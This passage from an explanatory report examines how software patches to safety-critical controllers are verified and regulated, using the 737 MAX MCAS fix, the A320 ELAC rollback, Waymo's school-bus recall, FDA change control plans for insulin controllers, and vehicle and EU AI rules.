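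The integrated analysis found one fault that nobody had linked to the crashes. A very unlikely failure inside a flight control computer could move the stabilizer and leave the pilots little time to react. Boeing added a monitor so that each of the two computers checks the other's stabilizer commands and can block them.

Pilots are part of this closed loop, so the FAA also needed evidence about them. Four airline crews flew realistic simulator sessions without instructions on what to do. Each crew faced at least four of seven prepared failure scenarios, which included a sensor that broke off at take-off and another that read 40 degrees wrong. The tests could reveal an obvious problem, but four crews were too few to show that a problem was rare. Even if all four handled a scenario well, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about half of all crews failing it.

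The independence of some of this testing is also in dispute, because a Senate Commerce Committee report alleges that Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The sensor comparison and the command limits are better protection because they don't require the pilots to act.

For the boundary claim, the FAA had to consider what happens when MCAS starts, when it finishes and when it shuts itself off. After a normal activation, MCAS returns the stabilizer to its earlier position. If the pilot has trimmed in the meantime, MCAS reverses only the movement it commanded after the pilot's last input, leaving the stabilizer at the pilot's new setting. Boeing also fixed a case where pushing the column forward could interrupt this return.

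Shutting MCAS off removes a function that Boeing had added to meet the rules, so the FAA flew the aircraft with Speed Trim and MCAS completely failed to confirm that it could continue and land safely. Stall tests showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules whether or not the two functions were working. The original certification had tested this condition less fully. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that turns without Speed Trim had gone only to 1.6 g and that stall approaches had ended one second after the stall warning.

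The FAA also measured the force needed to turn the stabilizer by hand. If a crew switches off the electric motor while the stabilizer is badly out of position, they have to use a cockpit wheel that gets harder to turn as speed increases. Boeing calculated the forces in a simulator, checked them against flight tests and used a mock-up to measure how hard pilots could push. FAA pilots then flew the most critical failures and found that turning the stabilizer by hand was adequate.

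The update preserved only some of the software's behaviour outside the targeted fix. Boeing kept the original activation thresholds for flights with working sensors, and the FAA states that pilots would notice no difference in a normal activation. But the update also extended MCAS commands to lower speeds. The aircraft can reach those speeds in a stall only when it is very light and at low altitude, which is too dangerous to test in flight, so the evidence came from simulation. Boeing also included several changes to the autopilot's low-speed behaviour that were unrelated to the crashes. Each of these changes widened the range of conditions in which the software behaved differently, and each needed its own evidence.

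Flight testing during development exposed at least one side effect: a warning light for an out-of-position stabilizer came on when it should not have. Boeing traced the warning to differences between the data reaching the two flight control computers and revised the software.

The FAA reviewed the whole stabilizer control system again, not just the parts Boeing had edited, and confirmed that some of the wiring ran too close together to meet a 2007 rule. The software patch had not caused this, and no regression test of the software would have found it. Boeing rerouted wires in 12 areas of the aircraft.

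### From an approved patch to a safe fleet

An approved design improves safety only once it is installed on the aircraft and crews know how to use it. Boeing revised or added eight emergency and fault procedures, and in September 2020 a board of US, Canadian, Brazilian and European authorities finished testing the proposed training with airline crews from several countries. All US airline pilots had to complete the new training before flying the MAX. The procedures and training support the boundary claim in particular, because the crew has to manage the flight after MCAS shuts off.

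On November 18, 2020, the FAA lifted the 20-month grounding and issued an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. Airlines had to install the new software, update the flight manual and test both angle-of-attack sensors on every aircraft. The sensor tests matter because the safety analysis assumed that two healthy sensors would agree. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), FAA inspectors also had to review in person each MAX built during the grounding before it could receive its own certificate.

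### Returning the Airbus A320 to an earlier version

A320 owners had a much quicker remedy. On October 30, 2025, an A320 pitched down without a command from the crew. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) identifies the flight as a JetBlue service from Cancún to Newark. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft lost a little altitude, and the rest of the flight was uneventful.

Airbus suspected version L104 of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which sends commands to control surfaces on the tail and wings. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025), the company's analysis showed that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. Thales, which makes the computer, said it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question, according to Hepher's *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*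 (2025).

On November 28, the European regulator, EASA, issued emergency order *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), which required airlines to replace L104 with an earlier version, L103+, before the next flight after November 29. Airlines could still make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair base. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) put the number of affected aircraft at around 6,000. Newer aircraft needed a recent software update reversed, which took a few hours at most, while older ones needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) imposed a similar requirement in the United States.

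EASA's replacement order, *AD 2026-0134* (July 2026), still described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". EASA had acted before the cause was confirmed because an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure. The new order also allows later versions of the computer that Airbus has approved for the aircraft, so airlines no longer have to stay with L103+.

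### What a rollback needs

A rollback replaces the patched policy with the previous one. If nothing else has changed, all the evidence for that version applies again, including any years of service. Nobody has to work out the effects of a new action or show that behaviour elsewhere is the same, because the old controller has already been certified.

The manufacturer must first have kept an approved version that airlines can still identify and install. The part numbers of L103+ and L104 differ only in their last digit (3945129117 and 3945129118 for the type that accepts new software directly). The first ch-aviation report mistakenly named L104 instead of L103+ as the version to install. An airline that made the same mistake would have reinstalled the suspect software.

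The old version must also work with the aircraft as it is now. EASA's orders depend on each aircraft's configuration, and Airbus revised its instructions to clarify which configurations were affected. The July order refers airlines to directives from 2018 and 2022 with further rules about which parts they may install, and gives them seven days from July 22 to amend their flight manuals. If the hardware, the manual or another program has changed since the old version was last in use, someone has to check that the old version still works with the changes. A rollback therefore needs its own change impact analysis, although usually a shorter one.

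Finally, the owner needs a reason to believe that the old version lacks the fault. Past service without a failure is weak evidence when the trigger is rare, since an aircraft may fly for years without encountering a similar burst of radiation. A known difference between the versions that explains the failure is a better reason. The owner also has to accept losing whatever the update improved.

Boeing could not use this remedy. The MAX had entered service with MCAS, and without it the aircraft did not meet the rules on control feel. Revision C of the requirements, the last to have a safety assessment, did not include low-speed commands. Boeing added them later because the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable without them.

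## Waymo's school-bus patch

Airlines could not fly the patched 737 MAX until the FAA had approved the new software, but driverless cars in the United States need no such approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates when it suspects a defect. The agency confirmed in *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) that it does not approve vehicle systems beforehand. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, patched its robotaxis under these rules in November 2025 because they had been driving past stopped school buses.

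An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign while children get on or off. Other drivers generally have to stop and wait until the signals end.

### One driving rule overriding another

The federal investigation began with a single incident in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. A Waymo with no safety driver came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation on October 17, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that mileage, the agency thought other such incidents were very likely to have occurred.

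Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report defects. The cars have features that keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could calculate that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on to clear the way.

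Those features predated the fault, which arose from a software release Waymo issued on August 20, 2025. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and by mid-September most of the fleet was using it. With the new predictions, cars waiting at school buses sometimes calculated that they were in the way when they should have stayed put. As with the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensors, an unchanged part became dangerous because of a change elsewhere. A change impact analysis of the August release would have had to trace the predictions to every driving rule that used them. Waymo's recall report does not mention such an analysis.

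The remedy put the two rules in the right order. In simplified form, the software's choices were as follows.

| Software registers active school-bus signals | Software calculates that the car is in the way | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | stays | stays |
| yes | yes | could drive on | stays |
| no | yes | moves out of the way | moves out of the way |

On this description, the patch region is the second row, and the new action there is clearly right. The patch helps only if the first-column entry is also right, because a car that fails to detect the signals is in the third row, where nothing has changed.

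### From hotfix to recall

Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, also on September 22, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued while the stop arm was still out. It is unclear whether this was the Atlanta case, in which the car came to a halt. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the cause. A safety committee decided on October 30 to issue a hotfix (a correction outside the normal release schedule), and Waymo installed it across the fleet between November 5 and 17.

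Waymo filed the recall on December 10, when all 3,067 affected vehicles had been running the new software for more than three weeks. Waymo owned them all, so it had no customers to notify and no cars to call in. The recall did not change how the vehicles drove, but it created a public record of the defect and a stated remedy that NHTSA could later judge.

A rollback like the A320's might have been quicker, since by Waymo's account the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Waymo doesn't say whether it considered one. NHTSA asked in a letter of December 3, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), whether each modified component could be interchanged with earlier versions.

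The older software may also have had the fault. Atlanta's public schools reported six violations between May and November 11, 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Any that occurred before August 20 must have had another cause, which a patch to the priority rule might not fix. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from September 25 to November 14. By early December, the Atlanta and Austin schools had together reported about twice as many violations. Some of the additional violations may not have led to citations, and some may have had a different cause.

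### What the schools counted after the patch

The Austin school district had cameras on its buses and kept a count of Waymo's violations. Its letter, published with NHTSA's investigation documents, listed 19 since the school year began. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. As of November 20, the rate of violations was 1.5 a week, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*.

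According to The Robot Report's account of the letter, five of the 19 incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Government Technology quotes the district's conclusion that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Waymo did not finish installing the patch until November 17, so some of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have it, which makes them weaker evidence against the finished patch.

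The later cases are harder to dismiss. Austin had issued its 20th citation of the school year by December 1, and the count had reached 23 when a second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), opened an investigation on January 23, 2026. Education Week (2026) quotes a district spokesperson saying violations continued after the recall.

Meanwhile, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had said that the updates improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", in a statement printed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo was making this claim by December 5, less than three weeks after it finished installing the patch, and that period included Thanksgiving week.

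The claim may still be true. Human drivers often pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before it decided on the recall. But a comparison requires the number of violations per stopped bus encountered for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, and Peña gave neither rate. He did cite Waymo's record of twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers crashes in general, and a car can pass a school bus illegally without hitting anyone. Being better than human drivers is also a lower standard than the law, which requires every driver to stop.

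### Limiting where and when the cars drive

The Austin district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. Atlanta's schools also asked for a halt at pickup and drop-off times. Waymo replied that it would not suspend service and believed the recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

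Such a limit is itself a patch, and an unusually easy one to verify. It applies during set hours, which a car can check against a clock, and a parked car can't pass a school bus. Waymo would also have lost more than eight hours of service each school day. If its cars are safer than human drivers overall, some of the trips they gave up would have gone to more dangerous drivers, who also pass school buses. The district would answer that it was asking only for a pause during the hours when children were boarding, until Waymo proved that its fix worked.

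Waymo accepted operating limits for two other defects in 2026. Its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, so as an interim remedy it tightened the weather restrictions on its service and updated its maps. When NHTSA acknowledged that recall, it told Waymo to file a description of the final remedy, which was still under development. Waymo's cars could also enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed, so it restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software, according to another NHTSA recall letter. Waymo had no finished fix in either case, but it believed it had one for the school buses, so the decision to keep driving depended on how good the evidence for the patch was.

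### The remote assistant's answer

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo was coming the other way. The street had no divider, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next.

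Three cars passed the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, an employee in Novi, Michigan, who advises the cars. After another car passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. Humans drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

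The car at first acted correctly, stopping before anyone else did and asking for help when it was unsure. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it moved off to avoid being in the way, which was the fault Waymo had patched. The patched rule may have been working as designed when the wrong answer to the car's request took it from the case in the table's second row to the case in the third.

The difference doesn't matter to a child at that bus stop. The closed loop includes the remote assistant, just as the 737's includes the pilots, so testing the driving software alone would miss this failure. Suppose the cars send 200 such questions a week and the assistants get 1% of them wrong. Even if the software makes no mistakes, that produces two violations a week, more than Austin was recording before the patch.

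The wording of the question may have contributed to the answer, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are active, and "No" could apply to either. Neither the video the assistant saw nor the reason for the answer is public. Almost six weeks earlier, in a letter dated December 3, NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria the software or a remote assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed.

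One possible safeguard is to ignore a "No" while the car's own cameras still detect flashing lights or an extended arm. This resembles the comparison of two sensors in the redesigned MCAS and has a similar drawback, since a false detection would leave the car stopped in the road with nobody able to release it. The account the NTSB published in March was preliminary. The agency had not issued a probable cause and was still investigating in November 2026, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

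### Where the patch region begins and ends

For the vehicle on a line, the patch region was an interval, and a sensor error of 0.01 was enough to put the vehicle on the wrong side of its edge. For Waymo's patch, the region depends on how the software interprets the bus's lights, its stop arm and sometimes a person's one-word answer. The lights flash, so a single camera image may show them dark, and the software has to combine several images. Passing traffic can hide the arm, as the three cars on East Oltorf Street may have done.

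Waymo and NHTSA also define the region differently. Waymo's remedy applies when the red lights are flashing or the stop arm is out, and its description of the defect covers only cars that had stopped or were stopping. NHTSA is investigating a larger set of situations, including passing a bus that is only preparing to load, for example because the arm has started to move, or one that is just finishing. That set also includes cars that never slow down because they fail to recognise the bus, which Waymo's description of the defect leaves out. Waymo could therefore show that its patch works everywhere in the region it chose without addressing much of NHTSA's concern.

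The region also has an edge in time, because the car has to move off eventually. The boundary claim requires that it do so only after the signals have actually ended and the children have cleared the road. If the software stops detecting the lights for a few seconds, it may treat the gap as the end of the stop.

Outside the region, the most likely side effect of this patch is that a car stays stopped when it should move, which can also be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In one case, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane, and an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet off the road. Regression tests for the school-bus patch should therefore include parked school buses, buses with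 a faulty arm, and cars that really are blocking someone.

### How many quiet weeks are enough

Suppose violations in Austin occur independently at a steady rate of 1.5 a week. The chance of seeing none in t school weeks is then e^(−1.5t), which is 22% for one week and 5% for two. At the usual 5% level, it would therefore take at least two school weeks without a violation to provide evidence that the patch had made any difference. Showing that the rate had fallen at least tenfold, to 0.15 a week or less, would take 20 such weeks.

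The same reasoning applies to encounters with buses. If each encounter has a probability p of ending in a violation, the chance of n independent encounters without one is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 300 encounters without a violation show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 1%. If the old software committed a violation once in 1,000 encounters on average, it would have had a 74% chance of completing 300 without one. Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation properly because the number of encounters isn't public, though NHTSA has asked Waymo for the number for each vehicle.

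Real encounters are not fully independent, so 300 passes of the same few bus stops say less than 300 passes of different ones.

Violations in Austin probably became less frequent after the patch, but they did not stop, and the city did not have even two violation-free weeks at the start. Its count rose by three between December 1 and January 23, a period with about five and a half school weeks after subtracting two for the winter holiday. At the old rate, we would expect about eight violations in that time. The chance of three or fewer at that rate is about 4%, or somewhat higher because the rate is estimated from only 19 cases.

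### The recall query

NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026 and opened a recall query to examine whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and will also examine what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the recall failed to fix the defect.

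Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's stated reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. This proves that the behaviour continued, but not that the patch had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the remedy was complete, and the period afterwards contained roughly 35 school weeks. If there had been 20 violations in the first period and 25 in the second, most would have come after the patch even though the weekly rate had fallen by about two-thirds. The real totals are confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) on the blog Bot Mutiny, whose author read the filing. Publicity may also have led people to report more of the later cases.

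Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. At the old rate, there would have been about 30 violations in Austin alone during the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. If the statement is correct and the district was still watching as closely, the rate in Austin had fallen at least tenfold. This is much better evidence than Waymo had in December.

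This evidence concerns citations, however, and the first violation that Waymo identified never led to one. It is also weak evidence about the November 2025 patch. Violations continued until at least January, so the improvement may have come from later software, changes to remote assistance or changes in where the cars drive. NHTSA is asking about the original remedy, which could have been inadequate even if Waymo's cars now handle school buses well. EcoloAuto reports that Waymo told the press it favours further discussion of how recalls should work for vehicle software that changes over time.

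In November 2025, Waymo could have gathered better evidence by replaying the sensor recordings from every known violation through the patched software, to check that each car now remained stopped. Replaying recordings of ordinary encounters would have shown where else the patch changed a decision. A replay is reliable only until the new software acts differently, because the other road users in the recording can't respond, so Waymo would have needed simulation to cover what came next. It could also have tested how often remote assistants misread a bus. Afterwards, the school districts' cameras could have provided an independent count of violations to compare with Waymo's count of encounters.

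Waymo may have done much of this, but in its report to NHTSA it wrote only that the hotfix followed "successful validation". Neither the patched component nor Waymo's regression tests are public. The same release contained other, unspecified "enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, so even a perfect record afterwards could not have shown which change was responsible. NHTSA's letter of December 3 asked for the tests, their results and every relevant change to the system since March 2020. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), Waymo's answers were due on January 20, 2026. That was nine weeks after the patch had reached the last car.

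## Changes agreed in advance: medical devices, cars and the EU AI Act

Some regulators let a manufacturer describe future changes, and the tests each change must pass, when it applies for approval. The manufacturer can later release those changes without applying again. This approach falls between Waymo's release of a patch without prior approval and the FAA's full review of the 737 MAX. Besides the technical question, the owner of a patched controller must then settle the legal question of whether the existing approval covers the patch or a new one is needed.

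### The FDA's three-part plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls such a document a predetermined change control plan. US law has provided for these plans since December 2022. FDA's current recommendations for devices that use AI are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which the agency issued on August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review. The recommendations aren't binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

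Under the December 2024 edition of the FDA guidance, a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, covering data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

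For a behaviour patch, the description would define the patch region and the new action, and the protocol would contain the tests for all three claims. The impact assessment resembles a change impact analysis, except that the manufacturer writes it before the change exists. It can therefore miss interactions with parts of the system that later change for other reasons, as the priority-vehicle rule did in Waymo's cars.

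*FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, says that each change in a plan must be specific, limited and verifiable, and must keep the device within its intended use. A general permission to "retrain on new data whenever performance could be better" would be neither specific nor limited, and extending a device from adults to children would normally take it outside its intended use.

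### When a change falls outside the plan

In a clearance letter to the pump maker Tandem, FDA (2025) explained that a departure from the plan requires a new submission if it causes a major change in intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the manufacturer releases such a change without a new submission, the device becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, which makes it illegal to sell. Ballard Spahr's summary of the rule is slightly broader than this legal test, because it says a change needs a new submission if it is outside the plan or fails the plan's criteria.

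The manufacturer makes the first judgment about whether a departure could be significant, much as an aircraft maker classes a change as major or minor. Even when no submission is needed, the manufacturer must review, approve and document the change under its quality system.

The manufacturer can't simply rewrite the plan either. The FDA treats an authorised plan as a technological characteristic of the device, so a change to the plan counts as a change to the device. Medtronic had to make a new submission in 2026 to add software updates to one of its plans.

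### Insulin controllers that already have plans

An automated insulin controller receives a glucose reading from a sensor under the skin, typically every five minutes, and sets how much insulin a pump delivers. These devices and the patient's body form a closed loop. Too much insulin causes dangerously low glucose (hypoglycaemia), and too little lets glucose rise.

*QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller*, a copy of FDA records from the consultancy Innolitics, lists 20 decisions on these controllers up to April 2026. At least five of those decisions, covering products from three companies, authorised a plan for future changes.

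| Controller | Date of decision | What the plan covers |
|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ+ (Tandem) | May 2025 | Changes to instructions and labels |
| SmartGuard (Medtronic) | August 2025, revised January 2026 | New sensors and pumps, and changes to existing ones |
| DBLG2 (Diabeloop) | December 2025 | New sensors and pumps, according to the company |
| SmartGuard (Medtronic) | July 2026 | Adds app and controller updates for moving therapy between two pumps |

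Authorised dosing controllers have plans for changes agreed in advance, but none of the published descriptions mentions changing how much insulin the controller gives at a particular glucose level. *Diabeloop bags FDA nod for DBLG2*, in Indian Pharma Post, reproduces a Diabeloop statement that describes a protocol for adding pumps and sensors. The full plans are not public, so they may allow broader changes.

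Tandem's plan is the narrowest. The company wanted patients to be able to use its controller with another insulin, Lyumjev, so it tested the combination for 13 weeks in 179 people and made a new submission. The plan itself allowed Tandem only to update the instructions, and it had to wait until the FDA had also cleared a compatible pump for Lyumjev.

Medtronic's plan covers new sensors, which leave the policy unchanged but alter the observations it receives, and therefore the doses. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the steps. The sensor must first meet minimum specifications that the FDA has reviewed. Medtronic then runs the controller on simulated patients and compares the results with limits set in advance, which are based partly on glucose outcomes from its clinical studies. If the sensor passes, engineers connect it to the controller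 and test the two together. Medtronic may then add the sensor to the list of compatible devices.

For a new pump, the plan requires the specifications and the integration tests but no simulated trial. If a sensor or pump changes and no longer qualifies, Medtronic must remove it from the list and tell users.

In January 2026 Medtronic extended SmartGuard to adults with type 2 diabetes and to two more insulins. The dosing algorithm was the same, and the FDA had already approved it for these uses as part of a complete Medtronic system. Medtronic reused the clinical evidence from that approval and ran no new clinical studies, but it still needed a new submission. The plan also needed new simulated test cases and limits for the added patients and insulins.

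The change closest to a behaviour patch was cleared without a plan agreed in advance. Insulet lowered the lowest glucose target that users of its Omnipod 5 controller could choose from 110 to 100 mg/dL. The FDA's clearance letter, reproduced by Innolitics, is dated December 3, 2025, 176 days after the agency received the submission. Insulet's main evidence was a simulated trial, which found that simulated performance with the new target was not unacceptably worse than real-world performance with the old one. An error in the simulator could therefore hide a difference between the two targets.

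### A plan for a patch at low glucose

Suppose a controller stops insulin whenever the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, and its manufacturer wants it to stop earlier if glucose is already falling. The plan below is invented, but its thresholds are similar to those of real controllers. Medtronic's low-glucose function, for example, also suspends insulin for 30 minutes to two hours.

| Part of the plan | Illustrative content |
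|---|---|
| Patch region | Readings from 70 to 79 mg/dL after 15 minutes of falling glucose, plus the rest of any suspension that starts there |
| New action | No insulin for at least 30 minutes and at most two hours |
| Data | Two weeks of recordings from each of 2,000 users, covering every permitted age group, insulin, sensor and pump; half reserved for the final test |
| Limit inside | In simulation, time below 70 mg/dL falls by at least 0.3 percentage points, with no increase in time below 54 in any age group |
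| Limits outside | Identical dose commands for identical inputs; in simulation, time above 180 mg/dL rises by no more than 0.5 points |
| Boundary tests | Starts just above and below each threshold, with sensor errors, missing readings, recent meals and recent doses, followed for 24 hours |
| Monitoring | Release to 1,000 users for four weeks before the rest |
| Rollback trigger | Any changed command outside the region, eight severe lows in the first four weeks, or a breach of the glucose limits |

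The patch region has to include the suspension itself. If glucose rises to 85 ten minutes into the suspension, the reading is outside the 70–79 band, but the patch is still withholding insulin. Defining the region only by glucose readings would misclassify the withheld insulin as a side effect, so the definition also needs a timer.

The two limits outside the region correspond to the two interpretations of the claim about behaviour elsewhere. The manufacturer can test the first limit by replaying recordings through both versions. Two weeks of glucose readings from 2,000 users, taken every five minutes, give about eight million inputs, half of them in the reserved set. Each version must receive the same glucose readings and insulin history, because both affect the dose.

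The replay can't show what happens to a patient after the patch has acted. Suppose the old version would have delivered 1 unit of insulin an hour throughout, and the patient's glucose would have fallen no lower than 72 mg/dL. The patch suspends delivery for 30 minutes, which withholds half a unit. If one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the missing half unit could leave it 25 mg/dL higher later.

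After the next meal, glucose might therefore peak at 190 instead of 165. If the unchanged part of the controller gives a correction dose when glucose is above 180 and aims for 110, it now delivers (190 − 110)/50 = 1.6 units, whereas the old version would have delivered none. A patch that only withholds insulin at low glucose has caused an extra dose at high glucose, and that dose could contribute to another low if the meal's effect fades sooner than expected.

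This is why the boundary tests follow simulated patients for 24 hours. Rapid-acting insulin acts for about six hours, according to Diabeloop's submission, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter. A test that ended when glucose left the region would miss the correction dose, and one that ended six hours later might miss part of the dose's effect.

Severe lows are too rare to be the only alarm. If they normally occur at a rate of 5 per 100 user-years, 1,000 users would have about four in four weeks. An alarm triggered by eight severe lows in that period would be false about 4% of the time. But if the patch doubled the rate, the count would reach eight only about half the time. The plan therefore also uses time spent below 54 mg/dL and time spent above 180 mg/dL, which sensors measure for every user every day.

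After a rollback, insulin delivered by the new version is still active, so the old version must receive the recent dose history. It must also be able to read any personal settings the new version has updated.

No published FDA decision shows whether the agency would accept such a plan. The plan goes further than the published descriptions of authorised plans because it changes the dosing policy itself.

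### Software updates to approved cars

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 22, 2021, governs vehicle software updates in countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. An authority approves each type of vehicle and also the manufacturer's process for managing updates, for which it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer doesn't have to list future updates.

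For every update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects a system covered by the vehicle's type approval. It must also identify the other systems that depend on the updated one, and record whether the update adds or alters functions or affects anything needed for safe driving. If the update affects the type approval, the manufacturer must ask the authority for an extension or a new approval. Otherwise it can release the update under its own approved process.

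The search for dependent systems could catch a fault like Waymo's, but only if an engineer thinks of the right interaction.

Inspectors can identify approved software by a code called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the relevant UN regulation (R79SWIN for steering under Regulation No. 79, for example). The manufacturer must change the code when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. If the manufacturer decides that a patch doesn't affect the approval, cars with and without the patch may carry the same code, and investigators would need the manufacturer's more detailed version records to tell them apart.

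The regulation also requires the vehicle to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway. This covers only failed installations, so a patch that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly needs a separate rollback trigger, like the one for the insulin controller.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. Such regulations take effect at least six months after the UN notifies member countries, so this one could apply around the start of 2027 at the earliest. The draft would require a safety case, monitoring of vehicles in service and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

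### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Providers must show through a conformity assessment that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before they put it on the market. Under Article 43(4), the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

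An unplanned patch is therefore not automatically a substantial modification. If the provider can show that the system still complies and its purpose is unchanged, the existing assessment remains valid. But a patch that undermines the evidence for accuracy or robustness could be a substantial modification even if it changes few weights.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in service don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the description to include the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

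The rule would suit a controller like DBLG2, if it counts as a high-risk AI system under the Act. DBLG2 has a module that adjusts its settings to each patient using past glucose and insulin data. The provider could document what the module may adjust and within what limits. A patch that engineers retrain in the laboratory fits the specific rule less well, but the general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment.

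These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they have been postponed to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 leaves the detailed requirements for cars and aircraft to the laws for those industries.

### Learned components in aircraft

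EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply its approach to particular areas of aviation. At that point, the standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States were still drafting ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning.

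EASA's earlier guidance, from March 2024, covers models that finish learning before approval and stay fixed in service. Under that approach, a retrained network is a change to the approved design. The developer would have to revisit every affected step of the original work, including defining the network's operating conditions, choosing the training data, training and testing. Aviation's existing rules for classifying changes would then determine whether EASA or the manufacturer approves the change.

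For a network with edited weights, this could mean re-examining most of the evidence. A separate patch network like REASSURE's would give the developer a reason to re-examine less of it.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

| System | Who decides whether a change needs new approval | Evidence for a planned or minor change | Must behaviour elsewhere stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Manufacturer, using a plan the FDA has authorised | Tests and limits fixed in the plan | Only if the plan says so; the device must remain safe and effective |
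| UN Regulation No. 156 | Manufacturer, using a process the authority has approved | Recorded assessment of affected functions and systems | No, but the manufacturer must assess effects on other systems |
| EU AI Act | Provider in the first instance | Documented changes and measures that maintain compliance | No, but the system must still comply |
| European aviation | Manufacturer or EASA, depending on the class of change | Impact analysis and renewed checks of everything affected | Checks must show that affected functions still meet their requirements |

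None of these regulatory systems requires the strict version of the elsewhere claim, in which every action outside the region is identical. A manufacturer could retrain a policy, change most of its actions slightly and still satisfy the rules if the results remained acceptable. Evidence that a patch changes no action outside its region isn't required, but it can make the required impact assessment much shorter.

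### Faster fixes and accumulated changes

The main argument for advance approval is speed. In seven FDA submissions for insulin controllers with public dates, the agency took between 57 days for the iLet controller (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2023) and 249 days for DBLG2 (FDA database). Some of that time may have been spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. During a review, patients keep using the old version, with any fault that the new one would fix. A plan also makes the manufacturer choose its acceptance limits before it sees the results, which removes the temptation to relax them for a patch that narrowly fails.

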